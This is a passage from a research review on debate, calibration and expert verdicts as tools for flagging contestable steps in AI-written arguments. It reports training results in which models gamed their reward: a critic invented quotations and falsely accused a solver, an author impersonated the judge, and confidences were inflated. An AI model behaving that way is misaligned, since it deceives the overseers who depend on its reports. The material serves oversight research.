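4. A program works out what those probabilities imply for the original claim, and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, ideally the one where the estimator's probability is furthest off, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
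6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

In each round the prover earns, on average,

weight × direction × (implied probability − earlier probability)

where direction is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover earns. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with one drawn at random using the estimator's first probability.

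Suppose the estimator gives "few jobs are lost" a probability of 0.5. The prover says this is too low and offers 2a and 2b, which together would establish the step. If the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9 and treats them as independent, the implied probability of the step is 0.81, so the prover earns 0.31 times the weight for that level. The estimator could avoid this loss by giving 2b a low probability, but the prover could then pick 2b, and the estimator would lose more if the human judge found it true. The weights grow by a fixed factor at each level, so the estimator loses more by being caught late than it could have gained earlier.

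Suppose the prover makes ten subclaims, all of which the conclusion needs. One is known to be false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator can assign each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true and assign zero probability to all ten being true. To gain, the prover has to pick a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true one, for which the estimator's 0.9 is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error falls to about 0.01. The estimator can therefore defeat the argument without identifying the flaw. It must be able to express how the subclaims depend on one another, though, because ten independent probabilities of 0.9 would leave the conclusion with a 35 percent chance.

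### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that humans judge correctly at the last level. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every subclaim in its own breakdown, and the breakdown must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fixed ρ.

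Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies. An argument that needs all twenty of its steps is more fragile, with a ρ of 20.

For a breakdown with d levels, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover who meets the conditions earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
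- Against any prover, there is an estimator that can hold the average payoff to the prover's accuracy times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. It needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's.

With ρ = 4 and two levels, an honest prover earns at least 1/64, while one that is right half the time can be limited to about 1/128, so a developer could tell from the payoffs whether training had produced a truthful prover. The second part doesn't need stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose but doesn't let a dishonest one win. The estimator's computation may grow about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a level, so the prover has to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The paper's 2025 first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

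The method could warn an overseer that an argument is unsound without showing a reader which step to check. The subclaim the prover picks is a natural candidate for a flag, since the prover predicts that the estimator's error will be largest there. But the theorem assumes that every subclaim has a right answer, and a subclaim such as "the gains outweigh the losses" may not have one.

The first attempt to train models this way failed. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to debate reading-comprehension questions. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative debates. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training, and say that small scale isn't the whole explanation. A larger model would be a much better test, because the Llama model sometimes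 failed to produce a valid probability before training. They also trained the estimator to match another model's verdicts on the subclaims, instead of giving it the opposing reward in the theorem.

### Whether debate helps judges

Most experiments have used a simpler kind of debate without branching. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates that consist of a single transcript, where the judge considers the whole argument and doesn't have to focus on one crux. This makes the process less brittle, but some questions can take an extreme amount of work to resolve. The results show whether an opponent helps the judge, but much less about whether the opponent finds the disputed step.

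*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments from 2022 in which short debates failed to help people with reading questions. Debate worked better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, reports that debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This case is more relevant to flags, because readers can see the whole argument.

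In two newer experiments, people gave their answers before and after a debate, and debate was compared with a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, and had Claude Opus 4.5 play both debaters.

| Judges | Help they received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
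|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, COVID-19 | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, science and technology | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, science and technology | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People improved after debates in both experiments and did slightly worse after hearing one adviser. Carro and colleagues' judges chose between two statements, so 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The model judges started out much more accurate and had less room to improve. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may be due to chance, but in most settings Carro and colleagues found no gain for model judges comparable to the one for people.

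*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* helps explain the mixed results for models. In its experiments on programming and logic problems, a critic could agree or disagree with another model's answer. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, compared with hearing only from the answer's author, and made no difference for the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from at least 67 percent without a critic to at most 31 percent with one.

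One critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals. If the same is true for finding contestable steps, one critique of the argument may be enough to find a good candidate to flag.

### Whether the opponent attacks the right step

A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly measured judges' verdicts, and much less often whether judges identify the real flaw. Part of their collection of flawed solutions tests this difference directly, using arguments that correctly call a program wrong but misidentify the error. An opposing model that made such an argument would win a debate scored only on the verdict, but it would flag the wrong step. Recchia and colleagues used the collection to test models as critics and did not stage debates.

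*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) comes closer, using a judge to score a small Qwen model's critiques on several qualities, including whether they identified the point of conflict and whether they were correct. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training on self-debate raised the score for identifying the conflict from 1.00 to 1.13 on one set of competition problems, but only from 0.93 to 0.95 on an easier set. On the hardest set, the score for correctness barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.47. Training may therefore make a model better at noticing where two answers conflict, which is the main skill flagging needs, without making it much better at saying which answer is right.

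A fuller test would use arguments whose steps readers have already accepted or rejected. Researchers could hide those verdicts from a model, have it attack each argument, and count how often it first attacked a step that readers had rejected. Choosing a step at random and choosing the longest step would be useful baselines, since sentence length predicted attacks well in online forums.

The test needs numbered steps, which can hurt accuracy during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that requiring short numbered steps in mathematical solutions lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall rapidly after the peak. That trial had no opponent, and the researchers suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Numbering the steps after the model has finished its argument would avoid the problem.

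### Training a model against its own objections

A model can also act as its own opponent. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, start from the observation that models often give up correct answers when someone challenges them with bad reasoning. They trained models on exchanges with three parts:

1. The model answers a question.
2. In a separate context, the same model argues against that answer, even where it appears correct.
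3. Back in its first role, the model rules on whether the opposing answer is right, and then gives a final answer.

A program compares the answers and the ruling with a known solution. The model earns a full reward for each correct answer and a smaller one for a correct ruling. It loses the same amount for abandoning a correct answer as for rejecting a valid challenge. The model never earns a reward for the opposing argument, so it can't learn to make its objections easier to dismiss.

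Abbasloo and Cheng tested the result on 327 questions with 17 challengers, most of them other models:

| Behaviour | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Gemma-2 9B before | Gemma-2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with the right answer when the challenger is wrong | 53.3% | 88.9% | 25.1% | 89.5% |
| Ends with the right answer when only the challenger is right | 84.1% | 53.3% | 93.2% | 55.4% |

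Some of this change comes from a general resistance to changing answers, since the trained models accept fewer good corrections. To separate this resistance from better judgment, we can multiply the odds of keeping a right answer by the odds of accepting a right correction. A model whose response doesn't depend on the challenge scores 1. Training raised this product from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma, so both models also got better at telling good challenges from bad ones. Training only for correct answers improved first answers but not the handling of challenges.

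Objections helped more when they addressed the model's actual answer. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen's accuracy after a challenge rose by 5.9 points with its own objections, but by only 2.7 points with challenges that didn't depend on its answer. Objections from a larger model raised it by 5.1 points, so the stronger opponent was no better.

This method trains the model to respond to objections but doesn't reward it for marking a step. It also requires questions with known answers, and Abbasloo and Cheng leave open whether it can work without them. For a contestable step, keeping the answer and giving it up could both be reasonable. The model might rightly stand by its recommendation after hearing the café owner's objection, but it should still tell the reader about the objection. If training taught the model only to accept or reject objections, it might treat this one as dealt with and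 leave out the flag. The ruling would need a third option, for objections that the model doesn't accept but that an informed reader might.

### Opponents attack what persuades

A debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, so the debater learns to attack the step where the judge is easiest to persuade, which may not be the step that informed people dispute. This happened in the Google DeepMind experiment, where researchers trained one model both to solve mathematical problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Late in training, the critic often pointed out steps that the solution had skipped, but it also quibbled over ambiguities in the wording of the problem. It rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the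 solver had misread the problem.

In a separate test, the critic quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when its reward depended on classifying them correctly. It was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic may therefore have good grounds for one objection but raise another because the judge is more likely to accept it.

Removing the critic doesn't solve the problem, because the author also learns to persuade. Without a critic, the author in this experiment began inserting text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, whereas with a critic it peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer.

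Without a word limit, the critic wrote at such length that it won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. This matters less for a flag, which needs only a step and a short objection. Letting the author reply to the critic raised the weak judge's accuracy almost to that of the stronger judge without a reply. The replies were poorly written, though, and full of capital letters and accusations.

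Another option is to use several judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, but no way of combining model judges produced a significant gain. When similar models discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer changed its verdict more often than a minority with the wrong one, while the pattern reversed in more varied groups.

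The objection is also weaker when the goal is to flag contestable steps than when it is to decide who is right. If an attack on "few jobs are lost" persuades economists who had accepted the step, that is fairly good evidence that the step is contestable, whether or not it is false. If the same attack persuades a weak model, that is evidence only about the model. A developer who can't afford economists as judges could score attacks the same way as flags, by comparing them with readers' recorded verdicts, and ignore who won the debate.

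## Attaching a probability to each flag

A flag of 70 percent means little until the reader knows what has a 70 percent chance of being true. It could be that:

- the step is false
- a given expert, picked at random from a panel, would reject the step
- the panel would split, say with at least a third on each side.

Suppose 60 percent of economists accept the step "few jobs are lost" and 40 percent reject it. The correct probability is 40 percent that a randomly chosen economist rejects the step, and 100 percent that economists disagree about it. Neither number shows whether the step is false, because that depends on what employers do once the law takes effect.

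A model can be well calibrated on one of these events and badly calibrated on another. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of a text that 60 percent of people label one way and 40 percent another. A model that chooses the majority label with 100 percent confidence has no calibration error, because tests usually count the majority label as correct. But that confidence is 40 points too high as a forecast of what a given person would choose. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) had already objected to this scoring in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

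A model that gives a 50 percent chance that a given economist rejects a step might be predicting that economists will divide evenly, or that they will all agree, without being able to predict whether they will accept or reject the step. It should therefore also give a probability that economists will be split.

### Three ways to score the probabilities

A model is calibrated if things it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Suppose it puts a 70 percent probability of rejection on each of 100 flags, and the experts reject 55 of the steps. The model is then overconfident by 15 points. To summarise such gaps across all its probabilities, researchers usually sort them into bins and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

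ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average probability − observed rate|

The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 100 flags score 0.55 × 0.3² + 0.45 × 0.7² = 0.27. If the model had said 55 percent each time, they would have scored 0.2475. The difference is 0.15², the square of the calibration gap.

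The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the probabilities rank the steps. It is the chance that a randomly chosen rejected step was given a higher probability than a randomly chosen accepted one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose an expert rejects 160 of 1,000 steps:

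| Probabilities the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% to every step | 0 | 0.134 | 0.50 |
| 60% to 200 steps (120 rejected), 5% to the other 800 (40 rejected) | 0 | 0.086 | 0.83 |
| 90% to the same 200 steps, 5% to the other 800 | 0.06 | 0.104 | 0.83 |

A model that gives every step the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't show a reader which steps to check. The overconfident model in the last row is more useful, and it is easier to repair because replacing 90 percent with 60 is enough. No such adjustment can make a constant number distinguish between steps. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which can change the ranking of methods. Anyone testing flags should therefore report AUROC and the Brier score as well.

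### Training for calibrated confidence

The easiest method is to adjust the model's probabilities afterwards, without retraining the model. Platt scaling does this with two constants fitted to a small set of labelled examples. It can lower a probability from 70 to 55 percent, for example, but the ranking of the steps stays the same.

Fine-tuning teaches the model itself to state better probabilities. An early version trained GPT-3 to state its measured accuracy on each type of question. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) fine-tuned two small models to state their confidence on grade-school maths problems, and their calibration also improved on harder maths and other reasoning questions. *LoVeC* (2025) argues that fine-tuning is limited because the model learns to match a score to a fixed text. Reinforcement learning can reward the sentence and its score together, and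 penalise confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones.

The standard reinforcement-learning design comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p. A scoring rule is called proper when honesty maximizes the expected reward like this. An honest model's expected reward is p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

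Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared term, a model that gave an answer certain to be wrong, with zero confidence, would get a reward of 0. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right, with that confidence reported honestly, would get −0.19 on average. The model would need to be about 65 percent sure of its answer before trying gave a higher expected reward than deliberately answering wrong. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

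Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. Their reward cut it to 0.03, while accuracy hardly changed (62.1 percent, against 63.0 with ordinary reinforcement learning). AUROC was only 0.69, so the model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right but was a much weaker guide to which answers were wrong.

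This reward needs changes before it can train flags. If c meant "an expert rejected the step", the model would earn a bonus for writing steps that experts reject. The developers should keep only the squared term. As with other rewards for flags, they should use it to train only the flag.

Later methods change how the model reports its confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that confidence written as text clusters on a few values, so it computes confidence from the model's probabilities for a special pair of tokens and trains that value directly. *CALIBER* (2026) asks for confidence before and after reasoning and trains each on a different target, because the first is about whether the model is likely to solve the problem and the second is about whether the answer it wrote is right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning. In all these methods,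 the confidence is still about whether an answer is correct.

### Confidence in one claim or step

A long answer needs many probabilities, and a single reward for the whole answer trains them poorly. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model divide factual answers, such as biographies, into claims and give a confidence for each. An automatic checker compared the claims with search results. When one reward covered both the truth of the claims and the Brier score of the confidences, about 95 percent of the confidences ended up above 0.9. Most claims were true by then, so high confidence everywhere was an easy way to earn reward. Differences in the claims from one answer to another also affected the reward more than the quality of the confidences did.

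Liu and Wang had more success with pairs of answers that made the same claims. In each pair, one answer kept the model's original confidences, and the other had confidences that a second model had corrected to fit the checker's results. Training the model to prefer the corrected version raised AUROC from 0.605 to 0.648 on one benchmark, but the Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.200 to 0.214. In a final stage, they rewarded the model for true claims but excluded the words and numbers expressing confidence from that training. AUROC rose to 0.667, and the share of true claims reached 84.4 percent, up from 78.1 percent before the confidence training.

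An AUROC of 0.667 means that a true claim gets higher confidence than a false one only two-thirds of the time. Flag probabilities would probably collapse in the opposite direction. Experts accept most steps, so a model trained with one combined reward might give every step a low probability of rejection. Pairs that contain the same argument and differ only in their flag probabilities would isolate the number that needs to change.

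Results are much better for steps in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested their company's 26-billion-parameter model on the 16,548 labelled steps in Zheng and colleagues' error-finding benchmark. The model had an AUROC of 0.972 without training on step labels. Fitting Platt scaling to 100 labelled solutions cut ECE from 0.073 to 0.011 and left AUROC unchanged. So if a model already ranks steps well, correcting its probabilities takes few labels. It is unknown whether any model ranks contestable steps this well.

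Some methods produce a number after each step that concerns the final answer rather than the step. *STEP* (2026) stops a multiple-choice solution after each step and reads which answer the model currently prefers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) finds that confidence based on token probabilities becomes less well calibrated as the reasoning continues, with ECE rising from 0.186 at the first position to 0.312 at the eighth. It compares that confidence with the correctness of the final answer because it had no labels for the steps. Flags based on such numbers would mark the points where the model was unsure of its answer.

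### Predicting what people will reject

Models predict disagreement less well than they judge correctness. Ni and colleagues asked models what share of annotators would apply a label, such as hate speech, to posts and chatbot replies. They compared reasoning models trained on questions with checkable answers with ordinary chat models built on the same base. On texts where people strongly disagreed, the reasoning models did better in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons. In a small sample, the reasoning models usually treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models took people's different backgrounds into account. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself probably didn't cause the reasoning models' worse results.

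Neither kind of model did well on those texts. Between a third and a half of annotators had chosen the minority label, so a program that always answered "half" would have been wrong by at most 17 points. The models, all from early 2025 or before, had errors of between 19 and 29 points in every setting, averaged over model sizes. A constant guess of half would be useless on a normal mix of texts, but the comparison shows that the models failed to recognise many even splits.

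More recent results suggest that models' outputs contain some information about disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agreed with a researcher about 89 percent of the time when the two other researchers agreed, and 66 percent when they didn't. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) found that people agreed more about texts for which a model put most of its probability on one label. This held for two models but was weaker and less regular for a third.

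Predicting one person's response to an argument seems to be harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5, judge whether an argument had changed someone's mind. The models were wrong in 41 to 46 percent of cases and agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Training on the whole spread of human opinion can improve such predictions. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) did this for forecasting with a small add-on model, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. It takes a question and another model's forecast, and returns a curve showing how plausible each probability is. The curve is a mixture of five Beta distributions, each with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much wider.

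Outcomes alone can't teach the calibrator how wide the curve should be, because each event either happens or doesn't, and both curves get the same score. So the training loss has two parts:

loss = −log(probability given to what happened) + KL(human forecasts ‖ predicted curve)

Here, the KL divergence used earlier to compare two readers' beliefs measures how badly the curve fits the histogram of people's forecasts. A mixture lets the curve have separate peaks when opinion is polarised.

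The data came from 11,355 resolved questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and the test questions all resolved after the training questions. For Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, the calibrator lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and ECE from 0.104 to 0.027. Without the human forecasts, the Brier score was 0.128, so including them improved accuracy only slightly, but it brought the predicted curves closer to human opinion for every model tested. The human crowd's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.061, far better than any model's.

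The human term is the valuable part of this design for flags, because it doesn't need an outcome. A curve with two peaks would show a split between rival schools of economists that an average hides. Nobody has fitted the calibrator to steps of an argument. Only part of its data records disagreement between people, since the Polymarket histogram is built from prices and shows how the market's view changed over time.

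### Combining the steps

If ten independent steps each have a 0.9 probability of being true, the chance that all are true is 35 percent, as with the ten subclaims in prover-estimator debate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general formula, (1 − ε)ᴺ for N steps that each fail with probability ε. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the answer is right only if every step is. Often, neither assumption holds for an argument.

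Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show how much independence matters. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads. Each has a probability of 0.5, and so does the pair, although multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the pair never succeeds. The step probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases. With ten steps at 0.9 each, the probability that all are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, depending on how the steps are related.

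Some correlations between steps barely change the chance that all of them are correct. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 8.9 percent of steps that followed an error and 3.1 percent of steps that followed a correct one. If each step depends only on the one before, this correlation raises the chance of ten correct steps from about 0.72 to 0.73. People's objections are probably much more strongly correlated, since someone who thinks the government shouldn't set wages may reject several steps for that one reason. If a given economist has a 10 percent chance of rejecting each of ten steps, the chance of rejecting at least one is 65 percent when the objections are independent, but only 10 percent when the same tenth of economists reject all ten. A model should therefore estimate separately whether an expert would accept the whole argument. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration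 for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists confidence over interdependent claims as an open problem.

A conclusion can also be true even if one of the steps is false. Suppose a reader would give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 if all ten steps were true, and 0.5 otherwise, because there are other reasons to believe it. With a 0.35 chance that all ten are true, the reader's confidence should be 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.64. Reporting 0.35 as the probability of the conclusion would badly understate the case for the policy.

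### Outside the training domain

Calibration usually gets worse on unfamiliar questions, though training often still helps. The model that Damani and colleagues trained had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 across six other datasets. On those six, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.40, and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had 0.46. Still, a probability that is off by 21 points on average is a poor guide for a reader. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, even though it answered very few of them correctly.

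Other results are less favourable:

- *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that corrections fitted on easy maths problems improved calibration on hard ones, while corrections fitted on hard problems generally made it worse on easy ones.
- In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on true correctness labels lost its advantage over other methods when the questions changed from trivia to biomedicine.
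- Agnihotri and Kapoor found that their model was overconfident on hard maths problems, where it gave answers an average probability of 0.28 and only 17 percent were right.
- The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still improved forecasts on Kalshi, another prediction market, but Platt scaling raised one model's ECE there from 0.097 to 0.148.

All these questions have checkable answers. "The gains outweigh the losses" has no such answer, so nobody can test whether a model's probability that it is false is calibrated. The model can instead estimate the probability that a given economist rejects the claim, which researchers can test by asking the economist. This makes value judgments as easy to score as factual claims.

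It also means that good calibration on checkable questions is weak evidence of good calibration on flags. Ni and colleagues call calibration and predicting disagreement "orthogonal abilities", and their reasoning models did worse at predicting disagreement, although other research had found that such reasoning improves calibration. A developer will probably need expert verdicts on arguments from the same field, but a small number may be enough to correct the overall level of the probabilities. When Agnihotri and Kapoor applied their maths correction to computer code, ECE was 0.142, and refitting it on 100 labelled code answers reduced this to 0.090. A hundred verdicts on wage arguments might fix a similar bias, but Platt scaling would leave the steps in the same order, so a model that ranked the wrong steps highest would still do so.

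## Checking flags against experts and against later events

Before relying on a model's flags, developers need to check whether the flags mark the right steps. They can ask experts who disagree about the conclusion which step divides them, but the experts can be wrong about this. Developers can also compare the flags with later events, which avoids relying on experts' accounts of their own disagreement but works only for steps that events can settle.

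### Experts looking for their own cruxes

In an adversarial collaboration, "opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests", as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues write in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues published an article on it in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

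The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and everyone else was an expert in the field. For eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

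Hardly anyone adopted the other side's view. The median sceptic began with a 0.10 percent chance of catastrophe and ended with 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant went from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 percent of scholars from other adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

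The institute had asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts the most on average. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who doubted the theoretical arguments would take a real demonstration seriously, and concerned participants would worry less if years went by without one. But the participants' own estimates implied that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the median pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

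The two camps' best cruxes were mostly different, so answering one camp's questions would often not change the other's views. Concerned participants ranked questions about alignment research highly, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Some popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI, were weak cruxes for both camps. A model that learned from public debate might flag those topics just because people write about them so much.

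The participants seem to have known roughly where they disagreed, but they had much more trouble naming evidence that would change their minds. They had to name events that anyone could observe by 2030, and the institute found larger disagreements about the longer term. The camps disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Any of these could be a step in a written argument, and flagging it would be reasonable.

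In the same study, both camps gave a probability of about 90 percent that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the mental work in nearly all economically important fields. The case for concern depends heavily on powerful AI arriving, but that step needs no flag because both camps already agreed on it.

The study shows that 22 motivated people found no question with a 2030 deadline that would greatly reduce disagreement about AI risk. Other people might find one, and opinions may have changed since 2023. The institute suggests that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because otherwise they would already disagree less. This can't be a general rule, because in case 1 of the wage example A and B expect different answers to one question, and answering it closes the whole gap.

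Both camps also found it highly informative to know whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. This matters when collecting expert verdicts, because ten economists who follow one another's views provide less evidence than ten who formed theirs independently.

### Questions from interviews

Asking people directly for cruxes still works much better than using popular questions. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Each interviewee gave a probability and then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, in some cases assuming an earlier event had already happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction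 if it did or didn't happen.

The same forecasters also rated ten of the AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with an answer by 2030, the interview questions had on average nine times the value of information of the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

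The ratio is large partly because the popular questions were nearly useless for this purpose. The best of them would remove 0.28 percent of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, would remove 6.34 percent. The platforms had also never tried to collect informative questions, since their users choose whatever interests them. The ratings came from eight people who had to make quick judgements about very unlikely events decades away.

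Most of the people who proposed the questions were worried experts, and those who rated them were sceptical forecasters. The raters tended to value questions about concrete harm, whereas the experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether developers had aligned AI. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because the samples were small, but it fits the result of the adversarial collaboration.

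A test of flags should therefore ask experts to name their crux and to give the probabilities that would show whether it is one. Suppose an economist who opposes the $15 minimum wage names "few jobs are lost" as the crux, but gives the policy a 0.30 chance of being right if few jobs are lost and 0.25 if many are. For step 3a, the premise that only the effects on low-wage workers count, the economist gives the policy a 0.7 chance if the premise is true and 0.2 if it is false. The dependence is 0.05 for the job-loss step and 0.5 for 3a. A model that flagged 3a would fail a test based on the named crux, although it had probably found the real disagreement.

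The calculated answer could also be wrong, because it relies on people's predictions of their own reactions. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will have answers in 2030, and researchers could then check whether participants change their minds as much as they predicted.

### How economists voted on the jobs step

Panels of experts are a cheaper source of verdicts, and one has voted on a statement close to step 2. The Kent Clark Center in Chicago asks leading economists whether they agree with short statements on policy, and its website shows the statements and the economists' comments. Harsanyi (2021) gives the percentages in *Biden and Krugman Are Misleading the Public about Minimum Wage*, an opinion piece against raising the minimum wage. The first two figures for 2015 match those in the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*.

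| Year | Statement | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | A $9 minimum would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment | 34% | 32% | 24% |
| 2015 | A $15 minimum by 2020 would make employment of low-wage workers substantially lower | 26% | 24% | 38% |
| 2021 | A $15 minimum would lower employment of low-wage workers in many states | 45% | 14% | 33% |

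Agreeing with the 2015 statement more or less meant rejecting "few jobs are lost". About a quarter of the panel agreed and about a quarter disagreed, so a flag on step 2 would have been right. Opinions were not especially strong, and Chicago Booth, the business school that ran the poll, reports that 5 percent of the panel felt strongly that employment would suffer.

Probabilities are harder to score. Suppose the model had said that a given economist had a 40 percent chance of rejecting step 2. If the uncertain economists count as not rejecting it, 26 percent rejected it and the model's estimate was 14 points too high. If they are left out, 52 percent rejected it and the estimate was 12 points too low. The test and the model both have to specify in advance what an answer of "uncertain" means. That choice also determines whether the panel counts as split. If a split requires at least a third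 on each side, the 2015 panel was split only when the uncertain economists are left out.

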